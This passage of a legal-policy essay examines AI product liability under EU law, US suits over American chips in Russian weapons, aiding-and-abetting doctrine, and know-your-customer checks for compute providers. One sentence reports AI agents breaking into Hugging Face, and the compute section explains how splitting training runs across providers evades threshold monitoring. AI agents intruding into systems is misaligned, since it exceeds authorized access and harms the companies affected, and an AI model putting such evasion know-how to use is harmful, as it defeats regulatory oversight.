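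Fine-tuning on the original developer's servers may have a different result. The Directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorizes or consents to it. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service has arguably consented to its customers' modifications, and so could lose the late-defect defense for the modified model. Under the American rule, the same service might count as ordinary technical help. The developer's best reply is that it consented to fine-tuning in general but not to this clinic's version. No court has yet had to decide between these arguments.

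Injured people normally have three years to sue after they learn of the injury, the defect and the firm responsible. Their right expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### Which harms are covered

Only individuals can claim compensation, not companies. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted data. The old €500 deductible for property damage no longer applies. National law determines the amount of compensation and whether it includes money for pain and suffering.

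The Directive's limits exclude much of the harm that AI causes, including discrimination, invasion of privacy, purely financial loss, and distress that falls short of a medical condition. A European applicant in Derek Mobley's position would have to sue under equality law, and an investor who loses her savings through faulty software would have to sue in contract or negligence.

Whether a victim can get compensation for damaged property or data can depend on what she used it for. If a coding model wipes a programmer's work files, she cannot get compensation for them, even if she also used them privately, but she can if it destroys a laptop she uses for both work and films. The Directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself.

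### Getting the evidence

The patient still bears the burden of proof, but once she has made a plausible case, the Directive requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the request proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. A developer may also have to compile its existing evidence into a usable form, such as a table of missed strokes drawn from scattered test logs. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft law expressly allows such orders, whereas Finland's would not require new material.

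Workday kept its bias tests from applicants by conducting them through its lawyers. Legal privilege also applies under the Directive, but Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries it does not cover communications with in-house lawyers.

The duty to disclose applies only to defendants. National law governs what other firms must hand over, so a patient who sues only the integrator may never see the developer's tests. She therefore has a reason to sue both from the start, even though she could recover the whole award from either.

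The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use. The EU's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes, which is much like the exploding toaster in American law. A chatbot that tells someone with the drooping face and slurred speech of a stroke to rest at home may qualify, but one that misses a stroke in someone with a mild headache probably does not.

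Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. In an AI case she does not have to explain how the system works or why it is hard to understand. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

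A presumption that the chatbot was defective does not establish that the model was, so the patient needs a separate finding on the model to hold its developer liable. The rule on technical complexity will probably be her best way to get one. If a nurse read the advice and passed it on, her mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the harm. But national law decides whether the defect counts as a cause when a human made the final decision.

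### Dividing a €300,000 award

Suppose a home heart monitor uses another company's model to decide when to sound an alarm. The monitor misses a dangerous rhythm, and the patient suffers brain damage. A court finds that both the monitor and the model were defective and awards her €300,000.

The two firms are jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the whole sum from either. She chooses the monitor's maker, which pays €300,000. It can then seek a contribution from the model developer, a right known as recourse. If the court sets the developer's share at 40 percent, the developer owes the monitor's maker €120,000, and the monitor's maker bears the other €180,000. The Directive creates the right of recourse but leaves the shares to national law.

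But if the developer is a small software firm and the monitor's maker agreed in their contract not to seek recourse, the Directive blocks the claim for €120,000, and the monitor's maker bears the full €300,000. To qualify, a firm must generally have fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting any linked companies. A start-up that a large group controls is therefore unlikely to qualify. The firm's size matters only when it first markets the component, so it keeps the protection if it grows later.

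The waiver binds only the monitor's maker. No contract can limit what either firm owes the patient, and national law cannot cap it. She could demand the whole €300,000 from the small firm, which would then have to recover €180,000 from its much larger customer.

| Who pays the patient | Position between the firms | Monitor's maker finally bears | Model developer finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's maker | Ordinary recourse | €180,000 | €120,000 |
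| Monitor's maker | Small developer, recourse waived | €300,000 | €0 |
| Small developer | Same waiver, developer seeks 60 percent | €180,000 | €120,000 |
| Either developer | Monitor's maker is bankrupt | €0 | €300,000 |

For full protection, a small firm therefore needs both a waiver and a promise from its customer to reimburse whatever the firm has to pay, and the customer must still be solvent when reimbursement is due. The bottom row shows that protecting the patient can leave a developer responsible for 40 percent of the harm paying for all of it. Otherwise, the patient would be left €180,000 short, although she had no part in choosing the monitor maker's business partners.

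The draft laws in Germany and Slovakia left out the special waiver rule for small firms. The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such waivers.

### What the AI Act makes suppliers tell their customers

A firm that may be liable for harm caused by someone else's model needs to know the model's flaws. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, requires developers to share some of this information. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give firms that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation covers, among other things, the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements for integration and training data. Developers of openly licensed models with public weights are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what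 the Act calls systemic risk.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. On August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties. About three weeks later, the European Commission began asking developers how they were complying, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

Article 25 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that sort emergency patients. The integrator of such a system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the integrator needs to comply with the Act. A company becomes the system's provider, the firm with the main legal duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. The original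 provider must then cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. An amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as hiring and emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Until the rules apply, an integrator that wants more than the Article 53 documentation usually has to negotiate for it.

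The Act has a separate test for firms that modify a general-purpose model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest treating such a firm as a model developer only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Hardly any clinic or specialist firm would come close to that threshold, and a firm that exceeded it would have a developer's duties only for the modification. But a few hours of fine-tuning could be a substantial modification under the Product Liability Directive if it gives the model a new and more dangerous purpose. A specialist firm could therefore be liable to an injured patient for €300,000 even if the Act does not require it to provide a model developer's documentation.

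Under the Directive, a breach of the AI Act can lead a court to presume that a product was defective, but only if the rule breached is a mandatory product safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its own operation. If an integrator sells a triage chatbot in January 2028 without the logging that the high-risk rules require, and the chatbot sends a stroke patient home, the court should presume that the chatbot was defective. If the integrator had sold it a year earlier, those rules would not yet have applied, and the patient would have had to find a logging duty in another law.

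Article 53 is a weaker basis for the presumption because it regulates what a developer must document, not how safe the model must be. A breach could matter more when the two firms divide the compensation between them. If the developer knew that its model missed irregular heartbeats and left this out of the documentation, the monitor's maker has a good argument that the developer's share should exceed 40 percent.

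### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have kept each country's negligence rules but made these claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If the claimant proved that a firm had broken a duty meant to prevent that harm, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

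The withdrawal matters most for people whom strict product liability does not cover. Suppose a bank's scoring system confuses a woman's records with someone else's, so the bank refuses her a mortgage and she loses the house she wanted to buy. Her loss is purely financial, so the Product Liability Directive does not help her. Under the withdrawn proposal, she could have sought the system's records from the bank or the supplier. If she proved a relevant breach of duty, she might not have had to prove how it produced the score. She would still have needed a national law that compensates financial harm caused by carelessness, and many countries restrict such claims.

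The gap also affects companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company cannot claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, and a developer can defend itself by proving that it had not yet put the system on the market or into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act to also cover testing and development.

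Socialist members also want the withdrawn directive back. Arba Kokalari, who led the Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, replies that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, but the fines go to the authorities, and the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. To rely on a breach of the Act, the woman who lost the house would have to make it part of a negligence claim under her own country's law and rules of evidence.

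## American chips in Russian missiles and the duty to prevent diversion

The EU's rules on defective components do not cover people injured by a component that worked as designed. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued three American chipmakers and a distributor over Russian missile and drone attacks. The plaintiffs accused the companies of negligent distribution, which means selling a product without reasonable care about who ends up with it. The suits did not depend on any fault in the chips, which were ordinary electronics rather than AI processors. A federal judge dismissed the case in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not connected the companies' conduct to the attacks.

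### Five attacks and four companies

The plaintiffs filed five suits in a Dallas county court on December 10, 2025, against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and Mouser Electronics, a Texas distributor. The death tolls below come from the Kyiv Independent's *15 Ukrainians are suing US tech factories over chips*, and most details about the targets and weapons come from Euromaidan Press' *Merchants of death*.

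| Date | Target | Weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 22, 2023 | Dormitory in Rzhyshchiv | Shahed drones | 9 |
| April 28, 2023 | Apartment building in Uman | Kh-101 cruise missile | 23 |
| June 13, 2023 | Warehouse distributing water in Kryvyi Rih | Kh-101 cruise missile | At least 12 |
| July 8, 2024 | Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv | Kh-101 cruise missile | 33 across the city that day |
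| April 4, 2025 | Playground in Kryvyi Rih | Iskander-M ballistic missile | 20, including 9 children |

The plaintiffs say buyers ordered many of the chips online in bulk and sent them to Russia through countries such as China, Iran and Bulgaria. They also accused Mouser of helping to move chips to shell companies controlled by Russian proxies, according to *Lawsuit filed on behalf of Ukrainians killed and injured* by B4Ukraine, a coalition whose members helped prepare the suits.

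Mikal Watts, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said the companies relied on a checkbox in which buyers promised not to ship to Russia, and did nothing to enforce that promise. A smuggler can easily make the promise falsely. The checkbox may therefore protect people in Kyiv less than it protects the seller, who can use it as evidence that the buyer lied.

*Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2025) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that the companies had "extensive notice" from government agencies, forensic investigations and the press. At a hearing in September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal told representatives of the three chipmakers that looking the other way was illegal. Four of the five attacks had already happened by then, so the hearing could help prove the companies' knowledge only for the fifth, the playground attack.

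Intel replied that it had stopped shipments to Russia and Belarus when the war broke out and held its distributors to the same export rules it followed. Mouser said it would answer in court. A Texas Instruments lawyer had told Congress that any shipments to the Russian military were "illicit and unauthorized." When some of the company's investors asked it to track where its chips ended up, the board answered that complete traceability was "unachievable." Even if the company could not trace every chip in its catalog, it may have been able to check its largest resellers.

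### Duty, foreseeability and cause

These were negligence claims, and the two sides argued mainly about duty and causation. In Texas, causation requires that the careless conduct was a cause in fact, meaning a substantial factor without which the harm would not have happened, and that harm of that general kind was foreseeable.

The companies' best argument on duty was that Texas law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The plaintiffs relied on an exception called negligent entrustment, which covers people who hand something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. That lender knows who is taking the car, but the chipmakers say they did not know the Russian military was the final recipient of their chips. A processor is also much less obviously dangerous than a car in a drunk driver's hands,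 since most of its uses are harmless.

Even if the companies owed a duty, a jury would need to know what it required. Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked about this at a hearing on May 19, 2026, described in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026). Robert Julian, representing the plaintiffs, answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." He could have given a more useful answer from the export rules he had just cited, which call for sellers to know their customers and look for red flags. A jury could ask whether Mouser investigated a new reseller that suddenly ordered chips common in missiles.

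The plaintiffs' strongest argument was foreseeability. Investigators had repeatedly found American chips in Russian weapons, and those weapons had repeatedly hit civilians. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the causal link between a careless act and an injury, but not if the risk of that crime was what made the act careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a burglar the key to a house can't escape liability just because the burglar committed the crime. Resale doesn't necessarily break the link either if the seller had reason to expect it.

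Cause in fact was the plaintiffs' weakest point. Their lawyers had photographed chips in the wreckage at the five sites and said some were the defendants'. The companies replied that the plaintiffs had not shown which semiconductors were in the weapons that injured them. *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed* (Curriden, 2026) also reports their argument that Russia could buy such parts legally before the stringent restrictions of 2022. A chip in a missile fired in 2023 might therefore have left the factory years before anyone had a duty to keep it from reaching Russia.

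A plaintiff who can trace a chip to a careless distributor must still show that more care would have prevented the attack. Suppose a missile factory needs 1,000 processors and gets 2,000 because five distributors each let 400 through. If any one distributor had been careful, the factory would still have had 1,600, more than it needed. Each distributor can therefore truthfully say that its own care would not have prevented the attack, even though the factory would have had no processors if all five had been careful.

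Courts have sometimes relaxed the usual test to address this problem. In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court did so for a cancer victim who had worked around several companies' asbestos, but it still required evidence of roughly how much each company's product had contributed. The Ukrainian plaintiffs would need comparable evidence, such as sales records showing how many of the missile factory's processors came through Mouser.

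### The dismissal in Dallas

The defendants had moved the suits to Judge Fitzwater's federal court, and he dismissed the case on July 1, 2026. Curriden (2026), in *Judge*, reports that Fitzwater found the plaintiffs had failed to plead cause in fact. He was ruling on their allegations, so he did not decide whether the companies had been careful.

The judge rejected the companies' argument that federal export law displaced the Texas claims. They had argued that such suits would interfere with foreign policy and let private citizens enforce rules that only the government may enforce. The plaintiffs pointed to a passage in the Export Control Reform Act that preserves other legal remedies. The judge's ruling on this point could help future plaintiffs with better evidence, although it does not bind other judges.

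They would also have to sue within two years, the Texas deadline for such claims. The three attacks of 2023 were older than that when the plaintiffs filed. Their lawyers argued that the companies had concealed their conduct until September 2024 and that war suspends the deadline. The hospital and playground cases were filed within the two years, so they did not depend on either argument.

### Parts made in 2026

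On August 12, 2026, a Russian Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone, came down over the Kyiv region with nearly 100 foreign components. Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, reports that Ukrainian military intelligence could date twelve of them. Seven were made in 2026 and five in 2024 or 2025. The newest included timing chips, apparently from the American company CTS, with date codes from January, February and March. At least one part went from the factory to a Russian drone in under six months.

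This weakens the argument that Russia is using up old stock, at least for these parts. It wouldn't have saved the Dallas suits, because the drone was not used in the five attacks, and CTS, Vishay and STMicroelectronics, which Yurchenko names as the makers of the 2026 parts, were not defendants. STMicroelectronics and Vishay described their compliance policies but did not explain how the parts had reached Russia. CTS did not respond.

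The speed may make tracing easier, because a distributor should still have its records of a sale from March and a date code narrows the search to a few weeks' production. But Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said the parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries, so a manufacturer that knows only its direct customers would still have to identify several other companies.

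American export fines give companies a modest reason to check whether their chips reach Russia. The Commerce Department imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia from January 2025 to November 2026, totaling $5.6 million, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Two of them also involved China. The department imposed much larger fines over exports to China alone. It fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million and Applied Materials $252 million, which is 45 times the total of the six Russia penalties.

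### Equipment that reports back to its maker

In August 2026, a different group of Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes long-range radio antennas. They say Russian forces use its antennas to connect drone operators with their commanders. Their complaint, DiCello Levitt's *Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc* (2026), contains eight claims under New York law, including negligent entrustment, defective design and aiding and abetting assault.

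Ubiquiti could allegedly see far more of how its products were used than a chipmaker can. The plaintiffs say tens of thousands of banned devices contacted Ubiquiti's servers for software updates, so its own data showed them operating in Russia and occupied Ukraine. They also say its exports to Russia rose more than 60 percent after the 2022 invasion, and that it kept supplying a Czech distributor after journalists exposed the smuggling in January 2026. According to the plaintiffs, Ubiquiti could have ended distributors' contracts or disabled the devices through an update, much as SpaceX deactivated Starlink terminals that Russian forces were putting in drones.

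These facts, if true, address a weakness in an earlier New York case. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the state's highest court held that handgun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained guns no general duty of care in how they distributed their products. The plaintiffs had not shown that the makers knew, or had reason to know, which distributors were supplying the illegal market. The Ukrainians can point to particular distributors and to a warning about them. They must still prove that Ubiquiti's antennas helped to direct the drones that hit them and that Russia could not easily have used other equipment.

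A supplier with a live connection to its product cannot always tell how the product is being used. Ukrainian intelligence found eight SIM cards issued by a Lithuanian mobile operator in drones that Russia launched in 2025. Jonas Ohman, who runs a Lithuanian group supporting Ukrainian soldiers, told Yurchenko that traffic from foreign cards looks like ordinary mobile communication. AI suppliers differ in the same way. A developer that hosts a model and finds a customer asking the model to choose bombing targets is in something like Ubiquiti's alleged position. If the customer only asks the model to translate radio messages, the developer may be no better able to recognize the military use than the mobile operator was.

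### General knowledge of misuse

Negligence can make a supplier liable for what it should have known. Aiding and abetting requires more. Between 2023 and 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in four cases against plaintiffs who tried to hold companies liable for helping others do wrong. Each case arose under a different body of law, so none settles every claim against a supplier.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which Congress had amended in 2016 to cover anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to certain acts of terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting on their platforms and did too little to remove the group. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that these allegations were not enough to make the companies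 liable. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, had no particular connection to the attack, and had not consciously and culpably taken part in it.

The Court said a supplier might still be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way or sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company had mailed a doctor far more morphine than his practice could use and had encouraged him to order more. A chipmaker selling through a public catalog looks more like Twitter, but one that arranges unusually large orders for a reseller after learning that the reseller supplies a missile factory looks more like the drug company.

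The 2016 amendment does not help the Ukrainian plaintiffs. Only US nationals, their estates and their heirs can sue under the Act. The claim against helpers covers only attacks by organizations that the US government has designated as foreign terrorist groups, and it has not designated the Russian army.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) came closer to the problem of diverted chips. Mexico sued American gunmakers for supplying dealers who allegedly sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. The 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act generally shields gunmakers from suits over criminals' use of their guns, but not if a gunmaker knowingly violated a law on gun sales and the violation caused the harm. Mexico argued that the gunmakers had done this by aiding the dealers' illegal sales.

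The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged any such aid. The gunmakers sold to wholesalers, not to the dealers, and Mexico had not linked the manufacturers to particular illegal sales. Knowing that some dealers would break the law, and failing to supervise them more closely, did not make the gunmakers accomplices. The Court did not decide whether the causal chain from an American factory to a cartel's crimes was too long.

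Chipmakers have no equivalent of the 2005 law, so the decision does not bar a negligence claim against them. Even that law has an exception for negligent entrustment by a seller. But the Court's reasoning on aiding would help Intel, whose chips also pass through independent distributors. The plaintiffs would need to show that the company knowingly supported identified smugglers, for instance by filling a distributor's orders after an investigator had named that distributor.

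### Specific notices in the Cox case

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices over roughly two years on behalf of Sony and other music companies. Each notice linked a subscriber's connection to illegal music sharing. Cox warned or suspended some of these subscribers, but it cut off only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills in the same period.

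In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 a work. An appeals court threw out the damages and part of the verdict in 2024 but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, which is liability for helping others infringe. The Supreme Court reversed that finding in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026.

The Court held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Cox had done neither, and continuing to provide an ordinary internet connection was not enough, even if Cox knew that a particular household would use it to infringe.

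Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but considered the majority's rule too narrow. Congress had protected internet providers from copyright damages if they adopted and carried out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor objected that a provider no longer needs that protection if it faces no liability for continuing to serve those infringers. Her objection is serious because the statute rewards providers for acting on what they know, and the majority's rule makes that reward nearly worthless.

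*Cox* interprets copyright law, and liability in that case might have forced the internet provider to disconnect a whole family, hotel or university because of one person's downloads. Ending a reseller's supply of missile parts has different consequences, so a court hearing a state claim against a chipmaker can decline to apply the *Cox* rule. The decision also leaves open claims against a supplier that tailors its product to wrongdoing, such as a developer that trains a model to copy a particular singer's recordings and advertises it for that purpose. A developer that sells general access to a model is in a position more like Cox's.

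### Technology made for the persecutor

Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has suppressed, accused Cisco of this kind of tailoring. They alleged that it had developed surveillance technology that allowed China to identify and arrest them, and had thereby aided torture and other violations of international law. On June 23, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* for reasons unrelated to what Cisco knew or built.

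Most of their claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' suits over violations of international law. An earlier decision had suggested that judges could, in rare cases, create new rights to sue under this statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, ruled that they cannot, because creating such rights is a task for Congress and these cases affect foreign policy. Without a right to sue over the violation itself, the plaintiffs could not hold anyone liable for aiding it.

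One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that the word covers those who cause the torture but not those who merely help. Congress had not mentioned aiding and abetting in the Act.

*Cisco* therefore closes two federal routes for foreign victims, however well the supplier understood its customer, but it does not bar claims under state tort law. The Ukrainians in Dallas relied on Texas law, and eight days after *Cisco*, Fitzwater rejected the preemption challenge to their claims. The Ubiquiti plaintiffs are suing under New York law for both aiding and negligence. State courts often consult the Supreme Court's reasoning on aiding, but they can set their own standards, as the Florida judge did when she let the aiding claim against Google proceed.

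### Deliberate ignorance

Liability that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason to avoid learning things, so courts treat some ignorance as knowledge. The leading civil case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), involved a company that bought a competitor's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied it. The company then asked a lawyer to search for conflicting patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that this was willful blindness, which requires that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

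A distributor that accepts a ticked checkbox from every buyer is probably careless rather than willfully blind, because it has not deliberately avoided learning about a particular buyer. It would be willfully blind if a sales manager suspected that a reseller in Kazakhstan supplied a drone factory and told the staff not to ask. The Ukrainian plaintiffs spoke of "willful ignorance," but the Texas Instruments board's opposition to a costly tracking system does not prove it, because the board may have objected to the cost.

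Proof of willful blindness would establish only that the supplier knew. After *Cox*, knowledge alone does not establish contributory copyright infringement, and after *Taamneh*, a supplier of routine services must have done something more culpable to be liable. A company therefore has less reason to avoid learning about misuse, since Cox received more than 160,000 infringement notices and still won, but it also has less reason to act on what it learns.

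Sellers have a stronger incentive to stay ignorant where knowing about one customer can turn an ordinary sale into culpable help. Suppose two distributors sell to the reseller in Kazakhstan. One investigates, learns that the chips go to the drone factory and keeps selling, while the other never investigates. The first could be liable for aiding, and the second probably could not, although the factory gets the same chips from both. Negligence law is stricter toward the second distributor than the law of aiding is, because a jury can ask what a reasonable seller would have discovered.

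But the Dallas case showed that negligence also has a weakness, because the plaintiffs had to connect the companies' conduct to particular weapons. The best evidence would probably be records of where the chips went, so a company that keeps none makes the connection harder to prove. European-style disclosure would not solve this, because a court cannot order a company to hand over records it never made. A court or legislature could instead require sellers of high-risk parts to keep resale records for several years, and presume a causal link if those records are missing. Sellers should be able to rebut the presumption, because even a careful seller can lose track of a chip after several resales.

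The same rule would be harder to justify for a hosted AI model. A developer that deletes customers' prompts after a day also destroys evidence of misuse, but patients and lawyers may have good reason to want their prompts deleted. Keeping the account holder's name and a record of safety warnings would preserve some evidence without storing every conversation.

Fines could also give distributors a financial reason to audit their resellers, but those for exports to Russia are too small. Suppose an audit would cost a distributor $300,000 and lead it to give up sales that earn $400,000 a year. The six penalties averaged about $930,000. If the distributor has a 10 percent chance of such a fine each year, its expected cost is $93,000, so it saves about $600,000 by not auditing. At the same odds, the audit would save money only if the fine exceeded $7 million, which is more than the Commerce Department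 collected in all six cases combined.

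## Know-your-customer rules for chips, cloud computing and hosted models

A distributor that saves money by not auditing its resellers is in much the same position as an American bank in the 1970s. From 1972 banks had to report large transactions, but regulators did not enforce the rule for more than a decade, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) draws on this history to propose requiring companies that rent out AI computing to check their customers as banks do. The US government has since applied parts of the idea to exported AI chips, and at least one model developer restricts a version of its model to approved organizations.

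### What a bank must find out

American law requires a bank to verify its customers' identities. If a customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank must check risky customers more closely, keep monitoring accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury.

Monitoring accounts works for banks because they process the payments themselves. If a bakery suddenly receives $400,000 from a mining company, its bank can see the amount and the sender and ask for an explanation. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents but usually can't see what the chips are computing.

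Bank customers soon learned to get around the checks. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split large sums across several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime in itself. Others hid behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a Treasury rule requiring companies to report their owners from January 2024 would help cloud providers too, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

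The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

### The 2023 proposal for cloud providers

When Egan and Heim wrote, the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. They opposed a complete ban on these rentals because they thought it would push customers to providers in other countries. Renting lets a provider cut off a customer's access to the chips at any time, which an exporter cannot do after a sale.

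Their checks would apply only to customers using about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. Training it cost an estimated $50 million. Customers who spend that much usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider already knows something about them.

The provider would collect the customer's registration documents and tax number, the names of its directors, and the home addresses and identity numbers of its beneficial owners. It would check these against government registries. It would also ask what the computing was for and look into anyone the customer rented it out to. It would report to the government any high-risk customer, such as a company on a sanctions list or one that asked for far more computing than the leading models need.

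The question about purpose is the weakest part of the scheme. Customers can lie, and some cloud services use "confidential computing," which technically prevents the provider from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim would rely instead on what the provider needs for billing and setup, such as the type of chip, the hours of use and how the chips are connected. From these details, a provider may be able to infer that a customer is training a model rather than running one, but not whether the model will read X-rays or design pathogens.

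### What a computing threshold can detect

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The provider can estimate this from its billing records, without seeing any of the developer's code. If the legal threshold were 2 × 10²⁵, the customer would cross it after about 58 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent, which would come after about 29 and 46 days. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

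The developer can avoid all this by splitting the job among three providers.

| How the developer rents the chips | Operations each provider counts | What each provider notices |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips from one provider for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Customer crosses the threshold after 58 days |
| A third of the chips from each of three providers for 90 days | About 1.04 × 10²⁵ | A 50 percent warning after 87 days |
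| 10,000 chips from each of three providers in turn, for 30 days each | About 1.04 × 10²⁵ | A 50 percent warning after 29 days |

Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one large cluster because the chips must exchange data quickly. This need makes it awkward to use three providers at once, but it hardly matters if the developer uses them in turn, because the developer can save the partly trained model at the end of the month and load it onto the next provider's machines.

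To catch such a customer, the providers would have to compare their customer records. Antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing this information, so Egan and Heim want the government to clarify what the law allows. They also mention a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the others. The method would fail if the developer used three shell companies and the providers did not trace them to the same owner.

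A threshold also misses small but dangerous models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some existing models raise concerns about biochemical weapons though they need little computing, and they would leave those to other safeguards. A fixed threshold will not stay useful for long either, because better training methods achieve the same result with fewer operations.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

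In January 2024, the US government proposed much broader checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The draft carried out two presidential orders, one that Donald Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, and one on AI that Joe Biden signed in October 2023.

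Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, meaning anyone with at least a 25 percent stake or substantial control. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome to verify. Each provider could have chosen its own methods, but it would have needed a plan for customers it could not verify, including when to refuse or close an account.

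Providers would not have had to verify American customers unless a foreign owner joined the account or someone resold it to a foreigner. But a provider would have had to decide whether a customer was American before verifying who the customer was, so a hacker with a false address in Ohio might have avoided verification. The bureau asked the public whether the information it planned to collect was enough to distinguish American customers from foreign ones.

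Providers would also have had to report to the government when they knew that a deal could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Being aware of a high probability of this would have counted as knowing. The department would have defined which models were covered, possibly by the amount of computing used to train them.

The draft required each seller in a chain of resellers to check the next buyer. American resellers had the same duties as the original provider and could adopt its program to save money. American providers had to make their foreign resellers verify customers and pass on reports of large training runs. But the draft did not treat American providers' foreign subsidiaries as American providers, which left customers another possible way around the checks.

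The i2Coalition, an industry group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on what customers certified about their AI models. This is reasonable up to a point, because the provider cannot inspect the model. But a dishonest customer can easily make a false certification, as with the checkbox in the suits over Russian missiles. A sensible compromise would let the provider rely on a certification unless its own records contradicted it, for instance if a customer that claimed to host websites rented 5,000 AI chips in one connected cluster.

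The proposal did not become law in the following year. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had been the basis for reporting training runs. His own 2021 order still supported the identity checks, but *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

### Conditions on exported chips

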